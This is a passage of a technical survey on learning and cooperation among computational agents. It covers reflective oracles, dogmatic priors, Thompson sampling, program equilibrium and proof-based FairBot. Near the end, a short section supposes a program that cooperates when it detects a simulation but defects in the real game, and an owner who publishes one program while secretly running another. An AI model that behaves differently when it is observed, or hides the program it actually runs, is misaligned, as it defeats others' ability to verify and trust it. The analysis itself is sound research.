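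Wyeth and colleagues prove that oracle-based players can also reach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game with many rounds. Each player's program obtains the source code of all the players' programs, works out the situation they create for it, and consults the oracle before each move. The resulting strategies are best responses after every possible history, even those that never occur. In the repeated running game with patient players, both grim triggers and constant defection meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the players cooperate.

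### A class that contains its own best responses

The players in that theorem know one another's programs. When players don't know these programs, solving the grain of truth problem requires a suitable class of strategies for their priors. For a fixed reflective oracle, a strategy is *oracle-computable* if some program that can consult the oracle chooses each action, after every history, with the probability the strategy assigns to it. This class includes every computable strategy, such as tit-for-tat and all the grim triggers.

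A prior over the class requires a numbered list of its members. Programs are easy to list, but some never choose an action after certain histories, and no computable method can identify all such programs. Completion turns every program into a strategy, so a list of programs is also a list of strategies.

The best predictor for programs that use a reflective oracle belongs to the same class as those programs. This would not be true with an ordinary oracle, which never randomizes. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the best predictor for programs using an ordinary oracle needs a stronger oracle. Giving the programs the stronger oracle enlarges the class, and the best predictor for the larger class needs an even stronger one.

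Wyeth and colleagues construct this predictor as a strategy ζ that *dominates* the class. This means that for every strategy π in the class there is a positive number w such that ζ(h) ≥ wπ(h) for every history h, where ζ(h) and π(h) are the probabilities that the two strategies give to the actions in h. This is the inequality P(h) ≥ wQ(h) that makes a Bayesian player's forecasts become accurate, so a player who uses ζ to predict an opponent will learn to forecast any strategy in the class.

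If the weights w are computable and add up to 1, ζ can be the weighted average of all the strategies. However, theorists often prefer to give simpler programs more weight, as in *Solomonoff induction*, a theory of ideal prediction that weights each hypothesis by the length of its shortest description. Those weights may add up to less than 1, and a program can approximate them only from below. Forecasting the next action then means dividing one such quantity by another, and a program may be unable to approximate the result even from below.

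The solution is to let ζ refer to itself. Let ha be the history h followed by action a. After h, a program chooses a with probability

S(ha)/ζ(h), where S(ha) is the sum of wπ(ha) over all strategies π.

Here ζ(h) is the completed probability that the program itself gives to h, which it finds by querying the oracle about its own behaviour after shorter histories. If the probabilities of the actions add up to less than 1, the oracle assigns the remainder. This completion never lowers a probability, so ζ(ha) is at least ζ(h) × S(ha)/ζ(h), which equals S(ha). The sum S(ha) is at least as large as each of its terms, so ζ dominates every strategy in the class.

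Suppose that each of two players uses ζ to predict the other. Player 1 can then consult the oracle before each move to estimate its expected utilities and find a best response. This best response is oracle-computable, so player 2's prior gives it positive weight. The same is true with the players reversed. Both priors therefore contain a grain of truth, and the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem hold.

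*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives an alternative construction. Its oracle answers questions about the universal predictor, and the predictor is a mixture over programs that can consult the oracle.

### How the class avoids the impossibility results

The class satisfies all of Nachbar's conditions except purity. Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy that shows how purity fails.

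Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be a list of all the programs. In round t, the strategy asks the oracle which of two actions Tₜ is more likely to take, and takes the other one. If Tₜ is deterministic, the strategy has zero probability of taking the same action as Tₜ in round t. Purity would require some deterministic strategy in the class to always pick actions to which this strategy gives positive probability, so purity fails. The strategy is itself on the list, say as Tₙ. In round n it asks the oracle about itself, as the self-defeating machine does, so it takes each action with probability 1/2.

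The class typically excludes deterministic best responses, such as showing heads whenever the two sides of the coin are equally good. To follow such a rule reliably, a program would have to recognize an exact tie, which the oracle's answers don't allow.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't cover games with computable payoffs, and Wyeth and colleagues add that its argument would fail with a reflective oracle anyway. In that argument, the history alone determines a player's forecast. With a reflective oracle, the forecast also depends on how the oracle completes programs that don't stop, which lets the oracle make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

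Foster and Young's players can't see each other's payoffs and can observe only past actions. A reflective oracle's answers, however, must be consistent with both players' programs, which contain their payoffs. The oracle can therefore coordinate the players in a way that observation alone could not.

### Corrections to the 2016 paper

The 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues focused on players who don't know what game they are in. It stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also applied to Bayesian players in a known repeated game, but it didn't prove this or construct the necessary class of strategies. A later paper by Wyeth and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, does both. It also corrects the claim that every player must know the others are Bayesian, which Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't require.

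The later paper also uses a stricter definition of the oracle. In the example of a program that stops with probability 0.8, the 2016 definition let the oracle randomize for any p from 0.3 to 0.5. The later definition allows this only at a single point q, which makes it easier to handle more than two actions and players with different sets of actions. *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, the paper's announcement, describes it as mostly expanding on definitions and algorithms that the earlier paper left implicit.

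### Must everyone share one oracle?

All of these results for several players assume that everyone consults the same reflective oracle. This assumption makes no difference in a single round of matching pennies, because every reflective oracle has both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. But in a game where both players win by matching, using different oracles can make them lose. If player 1's oracle has both players showing heads and player 2's has both showing tails, they fail to match even though each was certain they would.

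Repetition may not solve the problem. A player can learn any strategy that is computable with its own oracle, but a strategy that relies on another oracle may not be computable that way. The players could try to approximate the same oracle by running the same search program, but they would need to agree on the program in advance, and their current answers might still differ if one had run it for longer.

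Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this "critical" assumption is hard to justify, but they offer two cases in which it may be reasonable. First, a single agent that predicts its own behaviour can sensibly use one oracle for itself and its environment. The results should still hold if the environment doesn't use an oracle, as long as the environment belongs to the class. Second, and more speculatively, members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might share something like an oracle. Neither case covers two strangers who share only the rules of the game.

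Kusum's results suggest that a player could still learn something about an opponent outside its class. Suppose the opponent copies the player's previous move in even-numbered rounds but uses a different oracle to choose its moves in odd-numbered rounds. Kusum proves that the reflective version of Solomonoff induction learns any computable rule that fixes some of the entries in a sequence, even if the other entries follow no computable pattern. The standard version can fail to do this. If the sequence is the record of both players' moves, the theorem implies that the player's forecasts for the even-numbered rounds become accurate. It doesn't guarantee this for the odd-numbered rounds, so the player may never find a best response to the opponent's whole strategy.

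## What learning players converge to

A player that predicts its opponents with ζ, the mixture over all oracle-computable strategies, eventually predicts them accurately. Wyeth and colleagues use this to show that players converge to Nash equilibrium, first when they know the game and then, with a change in how they act, when they don't.

### When the players know the game

Theorem 21 of their paper applies Kalai and Lehrer's result to infinitely repeated games with computable payoffs. Every player uses ζ to predict each of the others and plays a best response to those predictions. For every ε > 0, there is almost surely a round after which play is always "ε-like" that of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

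The term comes from Kalai and Lehrer and applies to two probability distributions over the rest of the game. The two must agree on the probability of every event to within a factor of 1 ± ε, after excluding a set of futures that has probability below ε under both. The theorem gives no bound on how many rounds it takes for the distributions to become this close.

### How a prior can lock in bad play

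A player who doesn't know the game needs a prior over *environments*. An environment combines the game's rules with the other players' strategies, since a player may not be able to separate their effects from its own experience alone. In this setting, a grain of truth no longer guarantees that a player will learn to play well.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) demonstrates this with a *dogmatic prior*, which can be built around any computable policy, however poor. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The prior assigns weight 1/(1 + ε) to an environment that behaves normally while the player follows the policy but gives a payoff of 0 forever once the player departs from it. The remaining weight, ε/(1 + ε), goes to an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, so the true one has positive probability.

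A player with this prior expects to average at most ε/(1 + ε) a round after departing from the policy. If ε is 0.01, it will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 a round from doing so. Experience doesn't change this, because the two parts of the prior make identical predictions until the player departs, so their relative weights never change. If a player earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its policy gets only every third bit right, it will go on averaging 1/3, although guessing by coin toss would average 1/2.

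According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, theorists had conjectured that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward under a Solomonoff-style prior, would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. The dogmatic prior is one of the counterexamples. In pure prediction, replacing one such prior with another changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Acting is harder because a player sees only the results of the actions it takes.

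It is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes dogmatic priors. These priors depend on a programming language, since they give more weight to shorter programs. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that this language and a standard one can each emulate the other with few extra bits. With ε = 1/1000, emulating the standard language takes only ten extra bits. Emulation in the other direction mainly requires a description of the policy, which may be short.

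Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), applies the construction to two players of matching pennies who don't know what game they are in. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. Player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds. Dogmatic priors can keep both doing this forever. They never approach an equilibrium, because either could win every round if it alone changed strategy.

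The players in the example settle for one-third only because they don't know the game and fear a punishment that the rules of matching pennies don't allow. A player that knew the rules could win half the time on average by tossing a coin, whatever its opponent did, so no belief about the opponent could make it settle for less.

### Thompson sampling

A player can overcome a dogmatic prior by exploring more than a Bayes-optimal player would. One way to do this is *Thompson sampling*, which repeats three steps:

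1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the player's current beliefs.
2. Follow a policy that is optimal in that environment for one *effective horizon*.
3. Update the beliefs on everything seen so far, and draw again.

The effective horizon is the number of rounds after which a chosen small fraction of the total weight on future payoffs remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, half the weight remains after about 7 rounds and 1% after 44. The chosen fraction shrinks towards 0 over time, so the player commits to each draw for longer and longer.

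With the dogmatic prior above and ε = 0.01, a Thompson sampler draws from the ordinary mixture about 1% of the time. It eventually draws an environment in which departing from the policy yields more reward, departs, and finds that no punishment follows. A Bayes-optimal player gives the ordinary mixture the same 1% weight but never departs, because the expected loss from punishment outweighs the possible gain.

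Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*. This means that in every environment with positive prior probability, the expected gap between the player's future payoff and the best it could still achieve tends to 0.

The proof compares the true environment with the one the player has drawn. Thompson sampling keeps a positive probability of trying the optimal policy for each environment, so the player would have detected any large difference between how well either policy does in one environment and in the other. The policy that is optimal in the true environment would therefore do about as well in the drawn one. The player's policy does at least as well as that in the drawn environment, because it is optimal there. It also does about as well in the true environment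 as in the drawn one, so it is nearly optimal in the true environment.

This guarantee is weaker than the one in Theorem 21. The probability that the player is doing badly tends to 0, but the player may still do badly in infinitely many rounds. The guarantee also doesn't include a rate of convergence, which, according to the paper, is probably impossible to give for such large classes of environments.

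### When the players don't know the game

A strategy is an *ε-best response* if its expected payoff from now on is within ε of the best possible against the other players' actual strategies. Theorem 24 of Wyeth and colleagues covers any oracle-computable game, even one that never repeats and where players see only part of what happens. If the players' strategies are oracle-computable and asymptotically optimal in mean over all oracle-computable environments, then for every ε above 0 and every player, the probability that the player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1 over time.

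In the proof, the game and the other players' programs together form a single oracle-computable environment for each player. The player's strategy is asymptotically optimal over a class that includes this environment, so the single-player result applies. The players don't have to know how many others there are, or even that there are any. Leike adds that Thompson samplers can discount the future differently and draw their samples at different times.

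Thompson sampling can meet the conditions. It is asymptotically optimal, and Wyeth and colleagues show that it is also oracle-computable if the prior's weights are computable and sum to 1. Because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, Theorem 27 follows, which doesn't mention oracles. It states that there are limit-computable strategies for which the conclusion of Theorem 24 holds in every computable game, so the strategies don't have to be adapted to a particular one.

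In matching pennies, each player can guarantee itself 1/2 and the two payoffs add up to 1, so two Thompson samplers must both end up with about 1/2. They can do this only by showing heads and tails almost equally often and unpredictably.

### Whether they cooperate

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no such unique solution. Leike states in his thesis that the convergence result does *not* imply that two Thompson samplers will learn to cooperate in it, "since always defecting is also a Nash equilibrium". The outcome depends on their priors and on chance, as it does for Bayes-optimal players. Leike and colleagues note in their grain of truth paper that two Bayes-optimal players who each believe they face some grim trigger strategy either both cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

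The running game shows how the prior determines which of these occurs. Suppose each player assigns probability p to the other being a grim trigger, which never defects first, and probability 1 − p to the other being an unconditional defector. Let the discount factor δ be at least 1/3, so cooperating forever with a grim trigger is better than defecting against it.

- If the player opens with cooperation, it gets 2 in every round against a grim trigger, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − δ). Against a defector it loses 1 in the first round and gets 0 from then on. Its expected total is 2p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p).
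- If it opens with defection, it gets 3 once from a grim trigger and nothing from a defector. Its expected total is 3p.

Opening with cooperation is therefore optimal when

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

This threshold is 1 when δ = 1/3, 0.5 when δ = 0.5, and about 0.056 when δ = 0.9. Patient players thus need only a little optimism to cooperate. When δ = 0.9 and p = 6%, the expected total is 0.26 for cooperation and 0.18 for defection. When p falls to 5%, the expected total is 0.05 for cooperation and 0.15 for defection.

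Two players who each start with a 6% belief that the other is a grim trigger cooperate in the first round, conclude that the other is a grim trigger, and cooperate forever. If both start at 5%, they defect in the first round, conclude that the other is a defector, and defect forever. Both pairs have a grain of truth, because each player initially gave some probability to the strategy the other actually plays. That probability was 6% for the grim trigger in the first pair and 95% for unconditional defection in the second. Both pairs learn the truth after one round, but the difference of one percentage point in their initial beliefs gives each player in the first pair a payoff 2 higher per round for the rest of the game.

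If a 6% player meets a 5% player, the first cooperates once and the second defects. The second then realizes that it was facing a grim trigger, but by then neither can gain by cooperating. The second player has earned 3 instead of the discounted total of 20 it would have earned from cooperation.

### Richer priors don't settle the matter

A similar calculation shows that the players' initial opinions matter no less when the prior covers all oracle-computable strategies. Let δ = 0.9, and suppose each player gives 99% probability to unconditional defection and spreads the other 1% over the remaining oracle-computable strategies. A deterministic strategy that matches everything seen so far never loses probability, so the 99% can't fall while the other player keeps defecting.

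If a player cooperates, it loses 1 with probability at least 99%. In the remaining cases it can gain at most 30 in total, the value of getting 3 in every round. Its expected total is at most −0.69, whereas defecting forever never yields less than 0, so both players always defect. If the players instead assign the 99% probability to the grim trigger, cooperating forever is worth at least 19.7 to each, and any plan that starts with defection is worth at most 3.27, so both always cooperate. Theorem 21 covers both cases.

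Players can also settle into other patterns. Suppose each player assigns 99% probability to the opponent using a strategy that cooperates only in odd-numbered rounds and defects forever if the other player departs from this pattern. Both then follow the pattern and get an average payoff of about 1 a round. This belief works like a dogmatic prior, except that an opponent really could carry out the feared punishment. Beliefs of this kind can sustain many of the outcomes that the folk theorem allows.

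### The cost of exploring

With Thompson sampling, whether players end up cooperating depends partly on chance. In the earlier example, players expect a grim trigger with probability p and a defector otherwise, and δ is above 1/3. In the first round, a Thompson sampler draws the grim trigger with probability p and cooperates; otherwise it draws the defector and defects. Both players cooperate in the first round with probability p², and then they cooperate forever. Otherwise, both defect from the second round onwards.

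If δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, two Bayes-optimal players always cooperate, but two Thompson samplers cooperate in only a quarter of games. If p = 0.05, Bayes-optimal players never cooperate, whereas Thompson samplers do so in one game in 400. In both cases the samplers' beliefs about each other are exactly right, since each plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects.

Leike and Hutter warn that a player can satisfy a related notion of asymptotic optimality by entering a *trap*, a situation it can't escape and in which doing as well as possible is easy. The same objection applies to Theorem 24, because an ε-best response only has to come close to what is still achievable. A grim trigger opponent becomes such a trap after one defection. A Thompson sampler that defects against it while exploring gets no further cooperation, and defecting forever is then an exact best response.

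### What the theorems rule out

Both theorems rule out lasting exploitation. A player in the running game can always get at least 0 by defecting, so one player can't cooperate indefinitely while the other defects.

The theorems do imply that impatient players, those with a discount factor δ below 1/3, must approach permanent defection whatever their priors. A player who cooperates loses 1 and can gain in return only from the other player's cooperation in later rounds, which is worth 3 each time. Let S be the largest discounted amount of cooperation that either player ever expects from the other in an equilibrium. The return is then worth at most 3δS, and no player will cooperate for a discounted total of more than that, so S can be at most 3δS. If δ is below 1/3, this is possible only if S = 0. When δ is 1/3 or more, lasting cooperation is also consistent with the theorems.

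*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies an extreme case in which players plan only one round ahead. They forecast the others' next actions and respond only to that forecast. Under Kang's assumptions, they converge to an approximate equilibrium of the game played once, which in the running game means mutual defection.

Kang also shows that agents who sample from their beliefs and plan for the whole repeated game come close to one of its Nash equilibria, even if each has to learn its own payoffs from noisy observations. The result doesn't cover games such as rock-paper-scissors, and it doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Kang tested both kinds of reasoning by having copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, play one another in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. As the theory predicts,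 agents that compared longer plans could sustain equilibria that depend on future payoffs, while agents that looked only one round ahead generally could not.

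## Programs that read each other's code

Learning players can end up cooperating only if the game is repeated. In a single round of the running game, players defect even if they have a reflective oracle. Cooperation becomes possible in a single round if the players choose programs instead of actions, and each program can read the other's code before it acts.

### Program games

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action. If the players submit p₁ and p₂, player 1's action is p₁(p₂) and player 2's action is p₂(p₁). These actions determine the payoffs as in the original game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program.

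Defection is no longer dominant in the program game. In the original game, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains 1 because the other player's action stays the same. In the program game, only the other player's program stays the same, and it may respond to the switch with a different action.

A program that runs forever never outputs an action, so the rules have to cover this case. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a language without loops, so every program halts, and gives a very low payoff to anyone who submits an invalid program. The rules can also count a failure to halt as defection.

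### Cooperating with copies

Several people discovered program games independently. The economist Preston McAfee described them in an unpublished paper in 1984. Howard reached the same result in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and learned of McAfee's paper just before his own was printed. Rubinstein's *Modeling bounded rationality* (1998) also included the idea, and Tennenholtz later introduced the term "program equilibrium".

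Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation should reason in the same way, so whatever one decides, the other will decide too, and both should therefore cooperate. Howard took up this argument but replaced the players with programs that could examine each other, to avoid questions about free will. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's point that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

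McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all arrived at essentially the same program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players of the running game submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits anything else, the texts differ and player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 0 if its own program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 2, and the same reasoning applies to player 2, so the two copies are a program equilibrium.

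The program must recognize its own text. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself. Howard's program instead consists of instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the other program begins with the quoted text and then repeats it in quotation marks. Only an identical program passes this test. Howard published a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

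He also imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With the payoffs of the running game, each defector would score 0, while each code-matching program would score 8, with 2 from each of the other four copies and 0 from each defector.

### One extra space

Suppose player 2 submits the same program but with an extra space. The texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 0. This pair of programs isn't an equilibrium, since either player could get 2 by submitting an exact copy of the other's program. But the players submit simultaneously, so neither can copy the other's text. If each picks at random from n equally likely ways of writing the program, the texts match with probability 1/n, and each player's expected payoff is only 2/n.

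The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan (2026) in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, adds that one player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the two programs defect against each other because their text differs. The players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that is difficult if they write long programs at different times without talking to each other.

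Howard expected a population of programs that cooperate with their own type but defect against others that are almost identical. One of his remedies was to compare only the part of the program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest could differ. Nakayama generalized Howard's program so that it also recognizes similar programs.

A test that checks less than the whole program is easier to cheat. In an early tournament between programs that could read each other's code, many entries just looked for particular words in the opponent's text. As Oesterheld recalls in Filan's interview, the winner contained such words and defected anyway. Biologists describe a similar problem with the "green-beard effect", in which a gene produces both a visible label and a tendency to help anyone with that label. A mutant with the label but not the tendency gets help without giving any. Howard's program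 avoids this because its label is the whole program, including the part that cooperates.

### The folk theorem for program games

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could obtain by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least its minmax value. To achieve a given set of payoffs, all players submit the same program. It contains the agreed action for each player and, for every player i, the actions by which the others can hold i to its minmax value. The program then follows these steps:

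1. Compare the other players' programs with its own text.
2. If player i's program differs, carry out its own part of the punishment of player i.
3. If all the programs match, take its own part of the agreed actions.

The program also takes its player's identity as input, so the same text can produce a different action for each player. A player who submits a different program gets at most its minmax value, which is no higher than the agreed payoff. The proof is like that of the folk theorem for repeated games, except that the punishment comes in the same round as the deviation, so the players' patience doesn't matter.

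In the running game, suppose the players cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Player 1's expected payoff is then 3p₂ − p₁, and player 2's is 3p₁ − p₂. Both are at least 0 exactly when neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other. Every pair of probabilities that meets this condition is the outcome of some program equilibrium. No other pair is, because a player can always guarantee a payoff of at least 0 by submitting a program that defects whatever it reads.

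| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Always | Always | 2 | 2 |
| 60% of the time | Always | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| One-third of the time | Always | 2.67 | 0 |

The fourth row is Oesterheld's example from the interview. Player 2 would do better to cooperate less often, but any change to its program makes player 1's program defect, which leaves player 2 with 0. In the last row, player 2 always cooperates and does no better than under mutual defection.

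Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 0 against one that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes is also a program equilibrium. So the theorem, like its counterpart for repeated games, shows that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium but not that players will reach it. Having many equilibria also makes it harder for players to submit matching programs. If one player submits the program for equal cooperation and the other submits the program for the 60% arrangement, the texts differ and both programs defect.

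In 2010, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet published a version of the result for commitments, such as contracts or promises about prices. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes the players as choosing commitment devices, which respond to one another as programs do. The devices can't randomize, but players can choose among them at random and decide whether to let others see their device.

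Choosing devices at random lets the players coordinate their actions, which Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't provide for. Suppose each player tosses a coin and labels its device 0 or 1. The devices play one agreed outcome if the labels match and another if they differ. Each outcome has a probability of 1/2, and neither player can change that by choosing its own label. This coordination makes no new payoffs possible in the running game, because each player's action contributes a separate amount to each payoff. It can help in other games, for example by letting two drivers at a crossing take turns.

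### Simulating the other program

A program could respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy the action it takes, which rewards any opponent that cooperates. But if both players submit such a program, the two simulate each other forever.

Howard noticed this regress and considered what would happen if one program ran on a faster computer. If the faster program could always compute the slower one's action in time to copy it, the slower one would do best to cooperate. This doesn't resolve the regress for two equally fast programs. Howard also observed that for every program there would be another that could predict its moves, so no program would be better than all the others.

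Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves the problem with a program that sometimes skips the simulation:

- With a small probability ε, it cooperates without examining the opponent.
- Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program on its own text and copies the resulting action.

When two such programs meet, each simulation has probability ε of ending the chain, so an average of 1/ε programs run, including the first. If ε is 0.01, this means 99 nested simulations on average, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of more than 1,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that called it copies this, and so on back to the first, so both players always cooperate.

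To see whether this is an equilibrium of the running game, suppose the opponent submits a program that cooperates with probability q when it reads Oesterheld's program. The opponent's program gets the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so q is the same in both. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

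If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. If ε is above 2/3, it does best by always defecting. When ε is 0.01, an opponent that always defects gets 0.03 on average, and the player who submitted Oesterheld's program loses 0.01.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat. Cooperating without a simulation corresponds to cooperating in the first round, and copying the simulated action corresponds to copying the opponent's previous move. The probability of a further simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor δ. The condition that ε be at most 2/3 therefore matches the condition that δ be at least 1/3 for threats to sustain cooperation in the repeated version of the running game.

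The two players needn't choose the same ε. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), one of them can even set it to 0 and always simulate, as long as the other's ε is positive. The paper also shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with several programs that search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate.

One drawback is that the program cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally, although it could get 3 from them by defecting. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says it would be a mistake to cooperate with a rock that happened to have "cooperate" written on it, but that defecting against a program written by a strategic player may call for more caution. The player might have chosen at random between program A, which always cooperates, and program B, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with A.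 A program that meets A can't distinguish the real game from a simulation run by B, so if it defects, it may lose B's cooperation. Filan objects that an agent would then have to judge which things around it are agents, and that most, such as a water bottle, are not.

### What simulation can sustain

With three players, the obvious extension of Oesterheld's program simulates both of the others. Each simulation can then start two more, so the number of simulations tends to grow. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that if ε is 0.01, three such programs have only about a 1% chance of ever halting.

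Simulating one other player at random avoids this problem and is sometimes enough, but not if the punishment has to target a particular player. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can move 3 from either of them to the other. If both give and player 1 moves nothing, each player gets 6. A player who takes the 8 instead gains 5, so the other two must both act to deter it. Player 1 takes 3 from the defector, and the remaining player withholds 3 by taking its own 8. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it take the 8, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is defecting or punishing player 3.

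Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set the depth of its simulations in advance. The program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, giving them the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. Their counts are lower, so the simulations must end. The program can then use the history of simulated rounds to identify who defected first. It also has to store results it will need again, because otherwise the expected running time can be infinite.

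If all the programs can read the same random sequence, simulation can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minmax value. This includes payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

Without a shared sequence, the same holds for payoffs the players can obtain by choosing independently, provided that each player's action adds a separate amount to every payoff, as it does in the running game. Simulation can therefore sustain every outcome in which both players get more than 0, including the 60% arrangement, so like text comparison, it doesn't favour equal cooperation.

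In other games, simulation without shared random numbers can sustain fewer outcomes than text comparison. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Pirate 1 can get 14 by defecting, even if the others defect too. The others can prevent this only by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9.

Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout its simulations. Each of the other two programs then independently detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, so the probability that both hire a lawyer is at most 9/16. If they don't both hire one, pirate 1 gets 14 if it defects and 10 if it cooperates, an average of 13. Its expected payoff is therefore at least 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75, more than the 10 it gets from cooperating. If the others respond to a detected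 defection by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying on simulation alone can't sustain a payoff of 10 each in this game without shared random numbers, provided they don't punish a deviation by refusing to halt. Programs that compare texts can sustain it, because they can hold a pirate who deviates to its minmax value, which is at most 9. Even a program that defects only sometimes has a different text, so the other programs always detect the change.

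Two players can also face this difficulty. In another of their examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can keep all of this or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulated player returns the $4. If player 2 keeps everything with probability q, its expected payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). At q = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by always returning the $4. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if the simulated player returns the $4 both times, player 2 expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest when it always returns the $4 (q = 0).

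### Can agents show their code?

All these results assume that the program a player shows is the program that chooses its action. A company could publish one program and secretly run another. If it publishes a code-matching program in the running game but defects, it gets 3 instead of 2.

Tennenholtz avoids this problem by having a shared computer run all the programs, so the file that the other programs read is the one the computer executes. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, as a possible application. Agents on their owners' private machines would need some other way to prove which program they are running.

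The proof that a player will run the program it showed needn't be perfect. Suppose a player can replace its program without detection with probability s, and that the other program defects if it detects the replacement. In the running example, a player who tries this has an expected payoff of at most 3s, compared with 2 for running the program it showed. Cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium as long as s is at most 2/3. Detection must be more reliable in games where secret defection has a higher payoff relative to cooperation.

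Simulation doesn't require readable code. Cooper and colleagues point out that it can work on a large neural network, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the network. But the simulator must run the same program that will act in the real game, and that program must be unable to tell the simulation from the real game. A program that could tell them apart would cooperate in simulations, defect in the real game and get a payoff of 3.

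Cooperation also requires each program to be able to read the other. If player 2's program can't read player 1's, player 2's action can't depend on what player 1 submits, so player 1 gains 1 by defecting. Player 2 then does best by defecting too.

Some players would rather keep their code secret. Oesterheld notes in Filan's interview that stock-trading programs usually compete in a nearly zero-sum game, so their owners don't want rivals to know how they work. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, both players can gain from making cooperation possible. He gives the example of a charity that publishes the program it uses to divide its money among other charities.

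Human institutions are already partly transparent. Critch and colleagues observe that one company can read another's bylaws. But bylaws leave many decisions to people, so they reveal much less about a company's behavior than a program's code reveals about its output. Duclaux and colleagues consider full transparency a strong assumption for AI systems too, because outsiders may be able to query a system but not see how it works. They also study programs that have only partial information about each other.

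## Cooperation by proof

A program that compares texts may defect against programs that would have cooperated with it, and a program that simulates its opponent needs some way to end the chain of simulations. A program can instead search for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. The simplest such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

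Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which isn't obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev showed this in an unpublished draft. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, turned this result into a general theory of programs that act on proofs. The theory relies on a theorem about what a mathematical system can prove about itself.

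### Provability and Löb's theorem

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. FairBot uses *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), whose axioms describe the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and allow proof by induction.

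PA deals only with numbers, but any text, including a program or a proof, can be encoded as a number. Claims such as "this program cooperates with that one" or "this text is a proof of that statement" then become claims about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. Let □P stand for the claim that PA proves P.

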